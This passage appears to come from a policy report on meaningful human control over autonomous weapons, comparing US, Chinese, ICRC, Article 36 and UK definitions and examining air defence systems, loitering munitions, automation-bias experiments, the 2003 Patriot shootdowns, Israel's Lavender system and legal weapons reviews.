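The United States generally objects to new bans of this kind. In its 2024 submission, it warned that they could hold back precise "smart" weapons and leave armies using older ones that are more dangerous to civilians. The concern is fair, but the ICRC's proposals are narrower than it implies. An army could still use equally precise weapons to attack a civilian truck carrying ammunition, or an enemy soldier, as long as a person chose that target. It could not make such attacks when no person can choose the target because the enemy is jamming the link or events are moving too fast. Some armed forces want autonomy for exactly those situations,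 so the restriction has a real military disadvantage.

### Reasons and responsibility

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They derived the conditions by adapting a theory of moral responsibility that ties control to how an agent responds to reasons.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander would not want to strike a radar while an ambulance is parked beside it. A drone that dives at the radar whether or not the ambulance is there isn't tracking that reason. The commander might solve the problem by confining the drone to an area that ambulances cannot reach, but only if he knows the area well enough.

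The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects. American policy partly meets this condition. The 2018 paper states that machines are not "intervening moral agents" and that people remain responsible for using them. But a court could hold a commander responsible for a weapon he never understood, and that would not satisfy the tracing condition.

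Neither condition depends on how directly a person is involved in firing the weapon. An operator who approves a strike every few seconds without knowing how the software found the targets may not have meaningful control, while a well-understood weapon operating alone in a narrow role may be under meaningful control. This is a problem both for campaigners who want a human decision in every attack and for governments that treat a human click as proof of control.

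Amoroso and Tamburrini set a stricter standard in one respect, holding that human control must ensure that a moral agent, not an artificial one, makes the decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property. A weapon could track its commander's reasons perfectly and still fail this requirement if no person had decided on the strike. Which account is better depends on whether human control matters mainly because it improves decisions or because a human ought to make them. People who hold either view could support a treaty that banned autonomous attacks on people.

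### One radar hunt under four definitions

Suppose an air force believes that several mobile air-defence radars are hidden in a farming district 20 kilometres across, with a few villages in it. It launches one loitering munition with a single warhead. Its target profile is the signal of one model of military radar. The munition can search the district for two hours before a timer disables it. An operator can call off the attack while the radio link works, but the enemy often jams it. The software does not learn during the flight.

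This mission would probably fail Article 36's 2013 standard. The launch is a positive human action, and the commander can answer for the result. But the commander does not know which radar the drone will hit or what will be near it, so he probably lacks adequate information about the attack. The drone has one warhead and cannot carry out a series of attacks, but someone may still need to check the surroundings shortly before a strike near a village. The mission would be more likely to meet the standard in an empty desert, or against a single site that someone was watching.

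Under the US directive, the air force could carry out the mission. The directive does not treat a "specific type of target", such as one model of tank, as a group of targets that an operator has selected. The same applies to a model of radar, so the drone is an autonomous weapon. For offensive use, senior officials must approve it before development and again before fielding. If the operator had instead selected the radars of one enemy battery, and the drone was intended to attack only those, it could count as semi-autonomous and avoid that review. Neither case requires anyone to approve the individual strike. In their 2018 paper, the American officials cited weapons that detect radar signals as an example of autonomy that many states had already used sensibly.

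China's proposed ban would not apply to the drone either, because the ban covers only weapons that meet all five of its conditions. The drone is lethal, and whether it is autonomous in China's sense is debatable, since people set up the task. But it attacks only one kind of target and does not evolve. It may also fall outside China's "acceptable" category, because nobody can suspend it once the enemy jams the link. Many ordinary loitering munitions could fall into this gap between China's two categories.

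The ICRC's proposals would allow the weapon, because military radars are on the ICRC's list of objects that are military by nature and no person's presence triggers the drone. The target profile would have to exclude civilian radars, such as those at airports. The proposals might still not allow this mission, because the commander may be unable to anticipate and limit the drone's effects for two hours across a district with villages. The ICRC holds that commanders need tight limits and an absence of civilians, so the air force would probably have to shrink the area, shorten the search or keep the drone away from the villages.

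The definitions diverge further if the same air force reprograms the drone to look for people carrying rifles. The ICRC would ban the drone outright, and the drone would be even less likely to meet Article 36's standard. The US directive bars no class of target, so senior officials could approve the drone if they thought forces could use it lawfully. China's ban would still not cover it as long as its software did not evolve.

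### Whether vague wording helps

Governments may need some vagueness to reach agreement. Those with very different weapons can accept the same phrase and work out its meaning later. The law of armed conflict already contains binding standards that are vague. For example, every commander must obey the rule of proportionality even though, as Article 36 itself pointed out, nobody can say exactly when civilian harm becomes excessive. Lawyers refine the rule by arguing over cases.

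Article 36 also did not insist on particular wording. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control* quotes an Article 36 briefing that treats "appropriate" or "necessary" human judgement as the same idea as meaningful human control, or a similar one. On that view, the American directive and the campaign's demand were already close. But in 2018 the United States objected that people interpreted "human control" differently, and it rejected the term partly for that reason.

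The comparison with proportionality also has a weakness. The proportionality rule names what a commander must weigh, expected civilian harm and military advantage, but "human control" often does not specify what the human controls. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* observed that people had begun to use Article 36's phrase without "over individual attacks". Some might mean control over a weapon system, others over its critical functions or over each attack. A commander who can switch a drone on and off controls the system, even if he knows almost nothing about the attack it will make.

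British officials eventually accepted that they needed working definitions of autonomous weapons and "human control", which they called "an essential first step" for the 2017 talks, according to Article 36's *UK government*. But by 2022 Britain's formula, as recorded in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, was "context-appropriate human involvement", which is no more precise than "human control". In 2025 France, Germany and nine other European states sent the CCW expert group a paper on the "human element", which is listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The programme UNODA published for the September 2026 session included a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

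Looser language seems to have helped the experts agree on a text in September of that year. The text refers to both judgement and control, though Türkiye's disclaimer suggests that the experts may have agreed on very little.

A fair test of any definition of human control is whether it forbids a weapon that some armed force might want. Article 36's standard and the ICRC's proposals pass. China's five conditions nearly fail. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" also nearly fails on its own, because almost any weapon that works as its commander intends could satisfy it.

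The United States is right that fixed technical standards can become outdated. A two-hour limit might also be too long over a town and needlessly short at sea. These are good reasons to leave the amount of control unspecified, but much weaker reasons for refusing to say what humans must control or which targets are off limits. A treaty could combine a flexible duty of control with a few firm exclusions, as the ICRC suggests.

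Vagueness weakens a promise's legal effect more when a state makes the promise alone, because the narrower reading prevails if its scope is in doubt.

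## How new weapons change what counts as human control

A government can keep a promise of human control word for word and still acquire weapons that the promise once seemed to rule out. Officials can reserve the term "fully autonomous" for machines that nobody has built, or treat weapons already in service as the standard for new ones. They can count the work of programmers and planners as control. Jamming or the speed of an attack can leave the operator with no role in its last seconds. Software that proposes targets can do much of the target selection without meeting any definition of an autonomous weapon. Most of this has happened in Britain since Lord Astor's 2013 promise.

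### A bar that no weapon reaches

When Astor made his promise, he also told the Lords that fully autonomous weapons were "not yet in existence" and might never exist, according to Hansard. Other peers asked about existing machines. Lord Harris mentioned Mantis, a drone that its maker, BAE Systems, described as "able to think for itself". Lord West asked about systems that react to incoming missiles and torpedoes. Astor called such defences automatic rather than autonomous, which allowed the government to keep them without breaking his promise.

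Three months later Alistair Burt accepted an MP's plainer definition, based on what a weapon does once activated. When MPs asked how much human control was enough, Burt replied that forces would always positively identify targets as legitimate, with "an appropriate level of command authority and control", according to Hansard's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). Britain was therefore using the word "appropriate" nine years before "context-appropriate" became the official formula.

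In 2017 the Ministry of Defence adopted a much stricter definition of "autonomous" in its doctrine on unmanned aircraft, limiting the word to systems that can understand "higher-level intent" and decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* called this definition narrow and futuristic, and argued that it undermined Britain's commitment not to develop autonomous weapons. The academics Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, and Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, later made much the same criticism to a House of Lords committee.

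A drone that hunts radars doesn't understand anyone's intent, so under the 2017 definition it would not be autonomous even if it searched alone for hours. Britain could have bought any number of these drones and truthfully said that it had no autonomous weapons. The UK Government's page for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* confirms that the ministry has since withdrawn the doctrine, but the ministry has not adopted a less demanding definition. In 2024 it declined to adopt any official definition.

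### Air defence as the accepted standard

In the November 2014 answer that Article 36 reproduced, Astor said that a human authorised every release of weapons. He said that only a few defensive systems, such as the Phalanx gun, found their own targets, and that a human still had to authorise them to fire.

Nobody approves individual bursts when Phalanx is in automatic mode. A human authorises every weapon release in that mode only if switching it on counts as the authorisation.

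Few people objected to the Phalanx gun, because it shoots at missiles. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, observes that such older systems raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer ones. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that wants a treaty, wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control", because they work within tight parameters, target munitions instead of people, and let a human override them.

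The political scientists Bode and Watts thought this acceptance came too easily. *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) catalogues 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 short-range systems like Phalanx, 11 that defend a wider area, and six that intercept ballistic missiles. For each system, Bode and Watts recorded which targeting tasks the software performs and how upgrades had changed those tasks. Where they could, they added two rough indicators of how much room a human has to intervene: the time from detecting a target to firing at it, and the number of targets the system can handle at once.

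Several of the short-range systems reportedly respond in about six seconds. The Russian S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. People who worked on an Indian missile shield said it was so automated that a human might be needed only to abort an interception. Bode and Watts concluded that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision, in roles that were "minimal but impossibly complex". An operator has little to do for long periods and then has seconds to decide whether the computer is wrong.

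They also studied four systems involved in disasters. Three had shot down airliners: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. The fourth was the American Patriot, which had hit friendly aircraft. From these cases they concluded that meaningful control at the moment of use requires operators to understand how the system makes targeting decisions, know enough about the situation, and be able to question what the computer proposes instead of trusting it too much.

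The catalogue has weaknesses, most of which Bode and Watts acknowledge. They relied on manufacturers' publicity, ministry factsheets, think-tank reports and the press, and manufacturers and governments use "autonomous" to mean different things. They could not see the rules of engagement, so they often knew what a system could do but not how crews used it. Because they picked the four case studies for their failures, the cases show how control breaks down but not how often.

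Their larger claim is that decades of operating such systems have created an unspoken norm that a reduced human role seems appropriate. They use "norm" to mean a shared sense of what is acceptable, not a rule of customary law. Their evidence is indirect, because they infer the norm from what states build and use. A sceptic could answer that governments accept six-second guns because missiles leave no alternative, and would judge a drone over a town quite differently.

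In Britain, though, the reasoning clearly extends from one weapon to another. Burt said the human element in ships' missile defences was setting the parameters, and the crew of a radar-hunting drone does that too. To exclude the drone, a government would need a further test, such as whether the weapon stays in one place or whether civilians could be nearby, and Burt did not offer one.

### From the trigger to the lifecycle

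Britain changed its formula in June 2022, when a new policy required "context appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets", as quoted in a peer's question in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022). In Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, British members of the campaign welcomed the recognition that some weapons would be unacceptable but complained that the policy lacked detail.

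Ministers also conceded a good deal in this sentence. In 2013 they had said that they did not intend to develop systems that operate without human intervention. Now they were accepting weapons that find and attack targets themselves, on condition of human "involvement", a weaker word than "control". In 2023 an MP asked the defence minister James Cartlidge to agree that weapons should always be under direct human control and never operate autonomously. Cartlidge did not agree. Forces News reported that he repeated the new formula and said that Britain did not rule out putting AI in weapons.

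A House of Lords committee examined the policy that year and was surprised to find that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. The committee proposed defining a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can find, choose and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Burt had called almost the same definition correct in the Commons ten years earlier.

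The UK government refused to adopt the House of Lords committee's definition. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), it argued that existing law already forbids the irresponsible uses that worried the committee. It feared that campaigners would treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, and that a ban would threaten British defence while Russia was at war in Ukraine and less scrupulous states ignored it. It also objected that the definition is based only on what a weapon could do, so a ban might still cover a system whose users had blocked all autonomous behaviour.

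That last objection is reasonable, since a ban based on capability could cover drones that never attack without approval. But the government could have defined autonomous use instead of autonomous weapons. Without either definition, Parliament cannot tell whether a particular purchase breaks the promise.

Ministers offered control across a weapon's whole lifecycle in place of a definition. They consider humans to be involved whenever qualified people use their judgement to influence, direct or limit a system. This includes policy, testing and training before use; targeting procedures, parameter setting and monitoring during use; and investigations and software updates afterwards. The mix varies with the circumstances, so a battle at sea or a fast air defence system might justify more autonomy than a crowded city.

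Most of this is sensible. A commander who uses a badly tested weapon has little control over it, even if he fires it himself. But the engineer who decides how closely a radar signal must match the profile cannot know that an ambulance will park beside the radar two years later, and an investigation after the strike comes too late to prevent it. Early decisions make the operator's judgement better informed, but they cannot supply facts that emerge only during the attack. This is why Bode and Watts treat the interaction between operator and machine at the moment of use as decisive, and why the Lords committee called human control particularly important when a weapon selects and attacks a target.

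In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the UK Government finally defined fully autonomous weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. It said Britain has no such weapons. It could hardly say otherwise under this definition, which excludes any weapon whose human involvement ministers consider appropriate.

A ministerial answer published by Parallel Parliament clearly shows the effect. The minister called the British position "clear and unchanged" and repeated that Britain had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. The next sentence began "When deploying autonomous weapon systems", which Astor's listeners in 2013 would have struggled to reconcile with that assurance.

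Officials sometimes omit the assurance of human control altogether. In June 2025 an MP asked Luke Pollard, then minister for the armed forces, whether the rules on autonomous weapons were adequate. In Hansard's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Pollard refers repeatedly to international humanitarian law and never to human control. He was giving short oral answers, so this is slim evidence of a change in policy. Still, a promise to obey the law adds nothing to Britain's existing obligations.

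### Drones that could attack without approval

Loitering munitions search for targets, whereas air defence guns are usually tied to a ship or a base. This makes it harder to defend any idea of control that rests on setting parameters. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) extended their method to 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 states had acquired. They again used open sources, and added case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

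All 24 weapons appeared to have some ability to navigate autonomously, and at least eight seemed to have software for recognising targets or objects. Fourteen could carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people, which makes them very different from the radar-hunting weapons of the 1980s. Some makers had also begun launching them from aircraft, which greatly widens the area in which a strike might occur.

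Manufacturers advertised most of the drones as requiring a person to choose or confirm the target, and a majority had a function for calling off the strike. Bode and Watts take this as a sign that real-time human control is still a widely accepted principle, and they want states to make it law. But they also think the drones have a latent ability to find and strike targets without further intervention. If so, the approval step depends partly on software settings and orders, and an armed force could remove it without buying a new weapon or announcing the change.

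The evidence for this latent ability is weaker than that for the drones' range or warheads. It comes largely from sales material, which Bode and Watts could not verify, and sellers have reasons of their own for using the word "autonomous". Elbit Systems, an Israeli manufacturer, calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" and says in the same sentence that it strikes "operator-designated targets". So a company may advertise a drone as fully autonomous, and the government buying it can still describe it as fully under human control.

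### When the operator loses the link

An operator can approve strikes over a radio link only while the link works. Suppose she marks an armoured vehicle on her screen, and the drone's software locks on to the image and steers towards it. A few hundred metres from the target, enemy jamming cuts the video. According to one trade description that Bode and Watts quote, AeroVironment's Switchblade drones will keep following a marked target even if it moves, without the operator redirecting them.

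Under most definitions this is still a human decision, because the operator chose the vehicle. But she can no longer call off the attack if a family walks up to it. If the vehicle passes behind a barn and a similar one comes out, software that locks on to the best match has selected a target by itself. A few lines of code can determine whether a weapon only tracks the target it was given or can choose another, and neither the public nor other governments will normally see that code.

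Jamming gives armed forces a strong reason to let a drone's software finish an attack, or find another target, after the drone loses contact with its operator. A drone that stops its attack when it loses contact is useless against an enemy who jams well. Armed forces can also make this change without a new policy if officials regard it as a way of completing a mission that a person began.

Speed has a similar effect. In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said that with the speeds and reaction times involved there was "no other answer" than to use artificial intelligence. He was surely right about a missile seconds from a ship. Bode and Watts reply that the argument tends to be self-fulfilling, because each gain in speed creates a need for more automation. An army that faces faster drones buys faster defences, which gives its opponent the same reason to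 speed up.

Britain's armed forces minister, Al Carns, acknowledged this pressure in mid-2026 when he suggested that exceptional circumstances might require removing humans from targeting decisions, according to Gadget Review's *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention*. A technology site is a weak source for a change this important, and Carns was apparently raising a possibility, not announcing a decision. But if jamming counted as exceptional, the exception would cover much of any war against a well-equipped enemy.

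### Software that proposes the target

*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes how attention at first centred on AI inside weapons, while armed forces were increasingly using it in targeting decisions. Decision-support systems can sort through drone video, intercepted signals and satellite images and give an officer a list of targets. They can do this without counting as autonomous weapons, and the weapon used in the attack may be quite ordinary.

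The UK Government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (June 2026) allots £1.8 billion over four years to a Digital Targeting Web, a network that will connect "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors" (weapons and other means of attack). The stated aim is to strike faster than an adversary. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, from the London defence institute RUSI, supports the idea and argues that its success will depend on trust and on aligning organisations and technology.

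People can still make the decisions in such a network, and ministers could then repeat Astor's 2014 statement that a human assesses every target. But in 2014 Astor could also say that, with very few exceptions, humans had found the targets. An officer who chooses among a program's suggestions does not see what the program left out, and may not know why it ranked one building above another. Experiments can test how well people catch a program's mistakes. The British promise covers the officer's approval and does not mention the quality of the program's suggestions.

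The same plan includes £100 million for a taskforce whose projects include swarms of AI-enabled drones. The government has committed this money before publishing its promised policy on the responsible use of AI. MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire*, a company blog post, claims that the plan allows some future weapons to strike without a human authorising each attack. That would be the clearest break yet with the assurances of 2013 and 2014, but the claim needs better support. The plan's pages on the targeting web contain no such statement.

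### The evidence from recent wars

Armed forces have used AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, and in Iran and the Gulf during the campaign that began on 28 February 2026. "Semi-autonomous" usually means that a person selects or approves the target. Their use is therefore evidence that software is handling more of the tasks in an attack, but not that weapons are selecting targets without human approval.

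There are also claims of attacks without approval. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that activists at the Geneva conference of November 2026 said drones able to strike independently had been deployed in some conflict zones, though not widely. Campaigners for an urgent ban have little reason to play down the problem, so their statement that use is still limited is worth taking seriously. However, the article gives no specific weapon, place or date for the claim, and a drone able to strike independently may still have had an operator's approval.

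In the most famous case, which is older, reports suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones might have attacked targets in the Libyan civil war without human supervision. Many people have since called this the first combat use of an autonomous weapon. Hakan Güleryüz, the head of the company that makes the drone, responded that its autonomous technology was "mostly used for navigation purposes". That wording doesn't rule out other uses, and he had a commercial interest in the answer. Bode and Watts say only that the strike may have involved Kargu-2s.

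Their research on Ukraine has similar limits. They found references to artificial intelligence for only two drones in their catalogue, Russia's Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2, and such a reference does not establish that a drone picked its own targets in battle. Even for the Israeli Harpy, a radar-hunting weapon that experts commonly class as autonomous, they could not determine whether any force had used it in autonomous mode.

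None of this confirms an autonomous attack in Ukraine, Gaza, Sudan or Iran, but the lack of confirmation is not good evidence that none has happened. A loitering munition destroys itself on impact, and a video of the strike looks the same whether or not an operator approved it. To tell the difference, an investigator would need the control station's records or a witness from the crew, and armed forces rarely give investigators access to either. A government could therefore abandon its assurance in the field long before any outsider could prove it.

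### Accuracy and command

Defence ministries do not see these changes as a loss of control. The UK Government says AI has given Ukraine more accurate, more lethal and cheaper weapons. A drone that guides itself through the last few hundred metres may hit the vehicle its operator chose, whereas a jammed drone would crash into whatever was nearby. Software that compares thousands of images may detect a playground that a tired analyst would miss.

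Supporters also argue that the person at the trigger has never been the only one in control. An artillery crew fires at targets it cannot see, on the orders of a commander who has weighed the target and the risk to civilians. If a commander sets the area, time and type of target for a drone, and understands how it behaves, they say, a person still makes the important decisions. A senior officer deciding calmly in advance might even decide better than a frightened operator with six seconds to act.

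This is a good argument for some missions, such as defending a ship or attacking a well-surveyed airfield. It gets weaker as the weapon searches for longer and over a wider area, whereas a gunner's shell lands within a minute or two at a place someone picked. Command-level control is convincing only with tight limits on area, time and targets, and the British formula does not set any.

The claim about accuracy can mean that a weapon hits what it aims at or that it aims at the right thing. Better guidance clearly helps with hitting the target, but choosing the right one depends on the data, the target profile and the setting. A more precise strike on a wrongly identified house does not help the people inside. *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, from Queen Mary University of London, disputes the government's claim on these grounds, citing technical and human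 limitations, and warns that technological processes can replace moral reasoning.

Armed forces could settle part of this dispute by counting the civilians they harm with and without the new systems. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the research charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the British Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Until the ministry records this harm, ministers can report that their weapons hit their targets, but they will find it hard to show that fewer civilians die.

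## Whether human control can be measured and checked

An obligation of human control must include requirements that someone can test. A useful test has to measure what a person's approval adds, not only whether a person approves each strike, because someone can approve a strike without exercising any judgement.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. An operator with this bias may act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

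Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which some of the aircraft's features were obscured and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In some rounds they got no advice. In the others, a supposed team member recommended an answer after they had given theirs, and they could keep or change their own. The experimenters randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

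Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, and did so more often when the task was harder and when the adviser had been well tested. After advice from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

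The experiment's main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, which are not bias. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The experiment is better evidence of what makes people defer than of how often they are wrong to defer.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a follow-up that distinguished good advice from bad. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Considering only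 trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was a machine. Their training may explain the difference between the groups, but the study cannot prove it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their aversion to AI advice. The number of trials in the calculation is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people whose first answer was already right and so had nothing to change.

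Israeli soldiers have shown a clearer reluctance to trust software. *Black Box Warfare* (Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross, 2026) used a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying heavily on one study.

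Other experiments suggest otherwise. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. Participants reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed with them at random. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, no participant who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. But people may not notice when they defer to a machine, so their own accounts are weak evidence that they didn't.

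These results don't show whether human approval works in general, but they suggest that a ministry could measure how well it works for a particular crew and system by inserting known errors into an exercise and counting how many the crew catches. Such a test would not cover targets and alternatives that the software never displayed. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks (2026), software can narrow a commander's options long before the commander is aware that a choice has been made.

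### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it holds fire until an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries with operators at the controls shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as a missile homing on the battery's radar. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad because programmers had based them on missiles from around the world rather than on the threat from Iraq. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically,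 but the Tornado's faulty equipment did not reply. Most of the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from America, so the crew knew little about what else was flying nearby.

The operators had about a minute to decide, and they fired. They followed their rules of engagement and their training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

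Commanders then added a human step by keeping the launchers on standby, so that a battery in automatic mode could not fire until someone made its launchers ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), by John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, describes how this step contributed to the second shootdown. Radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and the officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that the crews should prepare, and did not know that his order would fire anything. But a battery was in automatic mode, so the order was enough to launch a missile, which destroyed a US Navy F-18.

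American rules already required "positive human control" of such systems. Hawley says that nobody ever clearly defined the phrase, and that officials considered the requirement met by little more than "a warm body" at the console. In his view, a highly automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He also doubts that any training can make people reliable at watching a machine for hours and then correcting it within a minute.

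The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, likewise found that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced only nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 friendly flights. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that better Patriot operators would not have been enough. He traces many of the system's faults to a development process that did not test whether crews could cope until it was too late to change the basic design. He finds a similar problem in the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The altitude readings on the ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was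 descending. The display had no indicator for changes in altitude, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during combat. The number of times a crew overrules its computer is therefore a poor measure of control unless someone also records whether the crew was right.

### Reported approval times in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender, a program that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza. An extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes an anonymous source as saying they usually spent about "20 seconds" on each person the program had marked, just long enough to check that the target was male. Fortune (2024) could not verify the accounts of the intelligence officers the investigation relied on, and noted that it named none of them.

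The Israeli military denies that its software selects targets. In a statement first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. It says a listing there cannot be the sole basis for identifying someone as a target. According to the statement, a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike after a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm. The statement does not give approval times. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

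Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that targets were approved within seconds were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* takes the reports more seriously and suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and fatigue could explain the hurried checks.

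The public evidence doesn't settle how officers reviewed files in practice. Accounts from a few anonymous officers cannot establish what was typical, and a written procedure shows only what staff were supposed to do. Records of when each officer opened and approved each file would be much better evidence, if the military kept them and let outsiders see them.

Even an accurate review time would need interpretation. Twenty seconds may be enough for the last of several officers to confirm a well-checked target, while an hour is of little use to an officer who cannot see the underlying intelligence. But a very short time makes it unlikely that one person checked much. In March 2026 the US admiral Brad Cooper promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). He added that AI could do in seconds work that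 had taken hours or days. His promise would be easier to test if he had said how much of the time saved would go to the person who decides.

Faster targeting can also increase total destruction in a way that checks on individual approvals would not detect. The law allows armed forces to attack lawful targets but does not require them to, and armies have often held back because they could not find or strike every target. Shereshevsky imagines a human team that identifies a hundred lawful targets in a year and a system that produces fifty a day. Even if every approval were careful and every strike lawful, the system could lead to far more destruction in total. He acknowledges that the argument is theoretical. He and the lawyer Yuval Shany discuss one remedy, which is to presume that a software-assisted strike is illegal if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. An investigator could at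 least check the harm against that threshold.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, after which the campaign group is named, requires the protocol's parties to conduct a legal review when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a weapon. The review must consider whether the weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Because the duty covers acquisition, a government that buys a foreign drone cannot rely solely on the seller's legal review.

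Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether the weapon causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They consider its normal or expected use, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. They may approve it with conditions, such as use only at sea. Their approval does not make any particular attack lawful, because the commander must still apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

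More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires them to review the legality of new weapons, but only about twenty are publicly known to have a regular review procedure. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons under its own rules. The protocol does not require a state to publish its reviews or show them to anyone. Even a rigorous review can therefore leave other governments with no way to confirm that a promise of human control is true.

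Autonomous weapons also make the review harder. A rifle will behave in service much as it did on the test range, but to review a drone that searches for and attacks radars, lawyers need to know how often it mistakes an airport's radar for a military one, how weather and decoys affect it, and what it does when it loses its communications link. They depend on engineers for the answers, and the engineers may have tested the drone in only a small share of the conditions it will encounter.

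The software also changes after the legal review. A correction to the battery gauge hardly needs a new review, but a new target profile or a lower threshold for a match could make a lawful weapon unlawful. Article 36 does not specify how large a change must be before the weapon counts as new. If the drone keeps learning in service, it may soon differ from the version the lawyers approved. A state can deal with much of this by freezing the software before deployment and reviewing every later change to the functions that identify, select and engage targets. That is feasible in peacetime, but harder in a war in which engineers must respond quickly to each new form of jamming.

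### Why inspecting the drone is not enough

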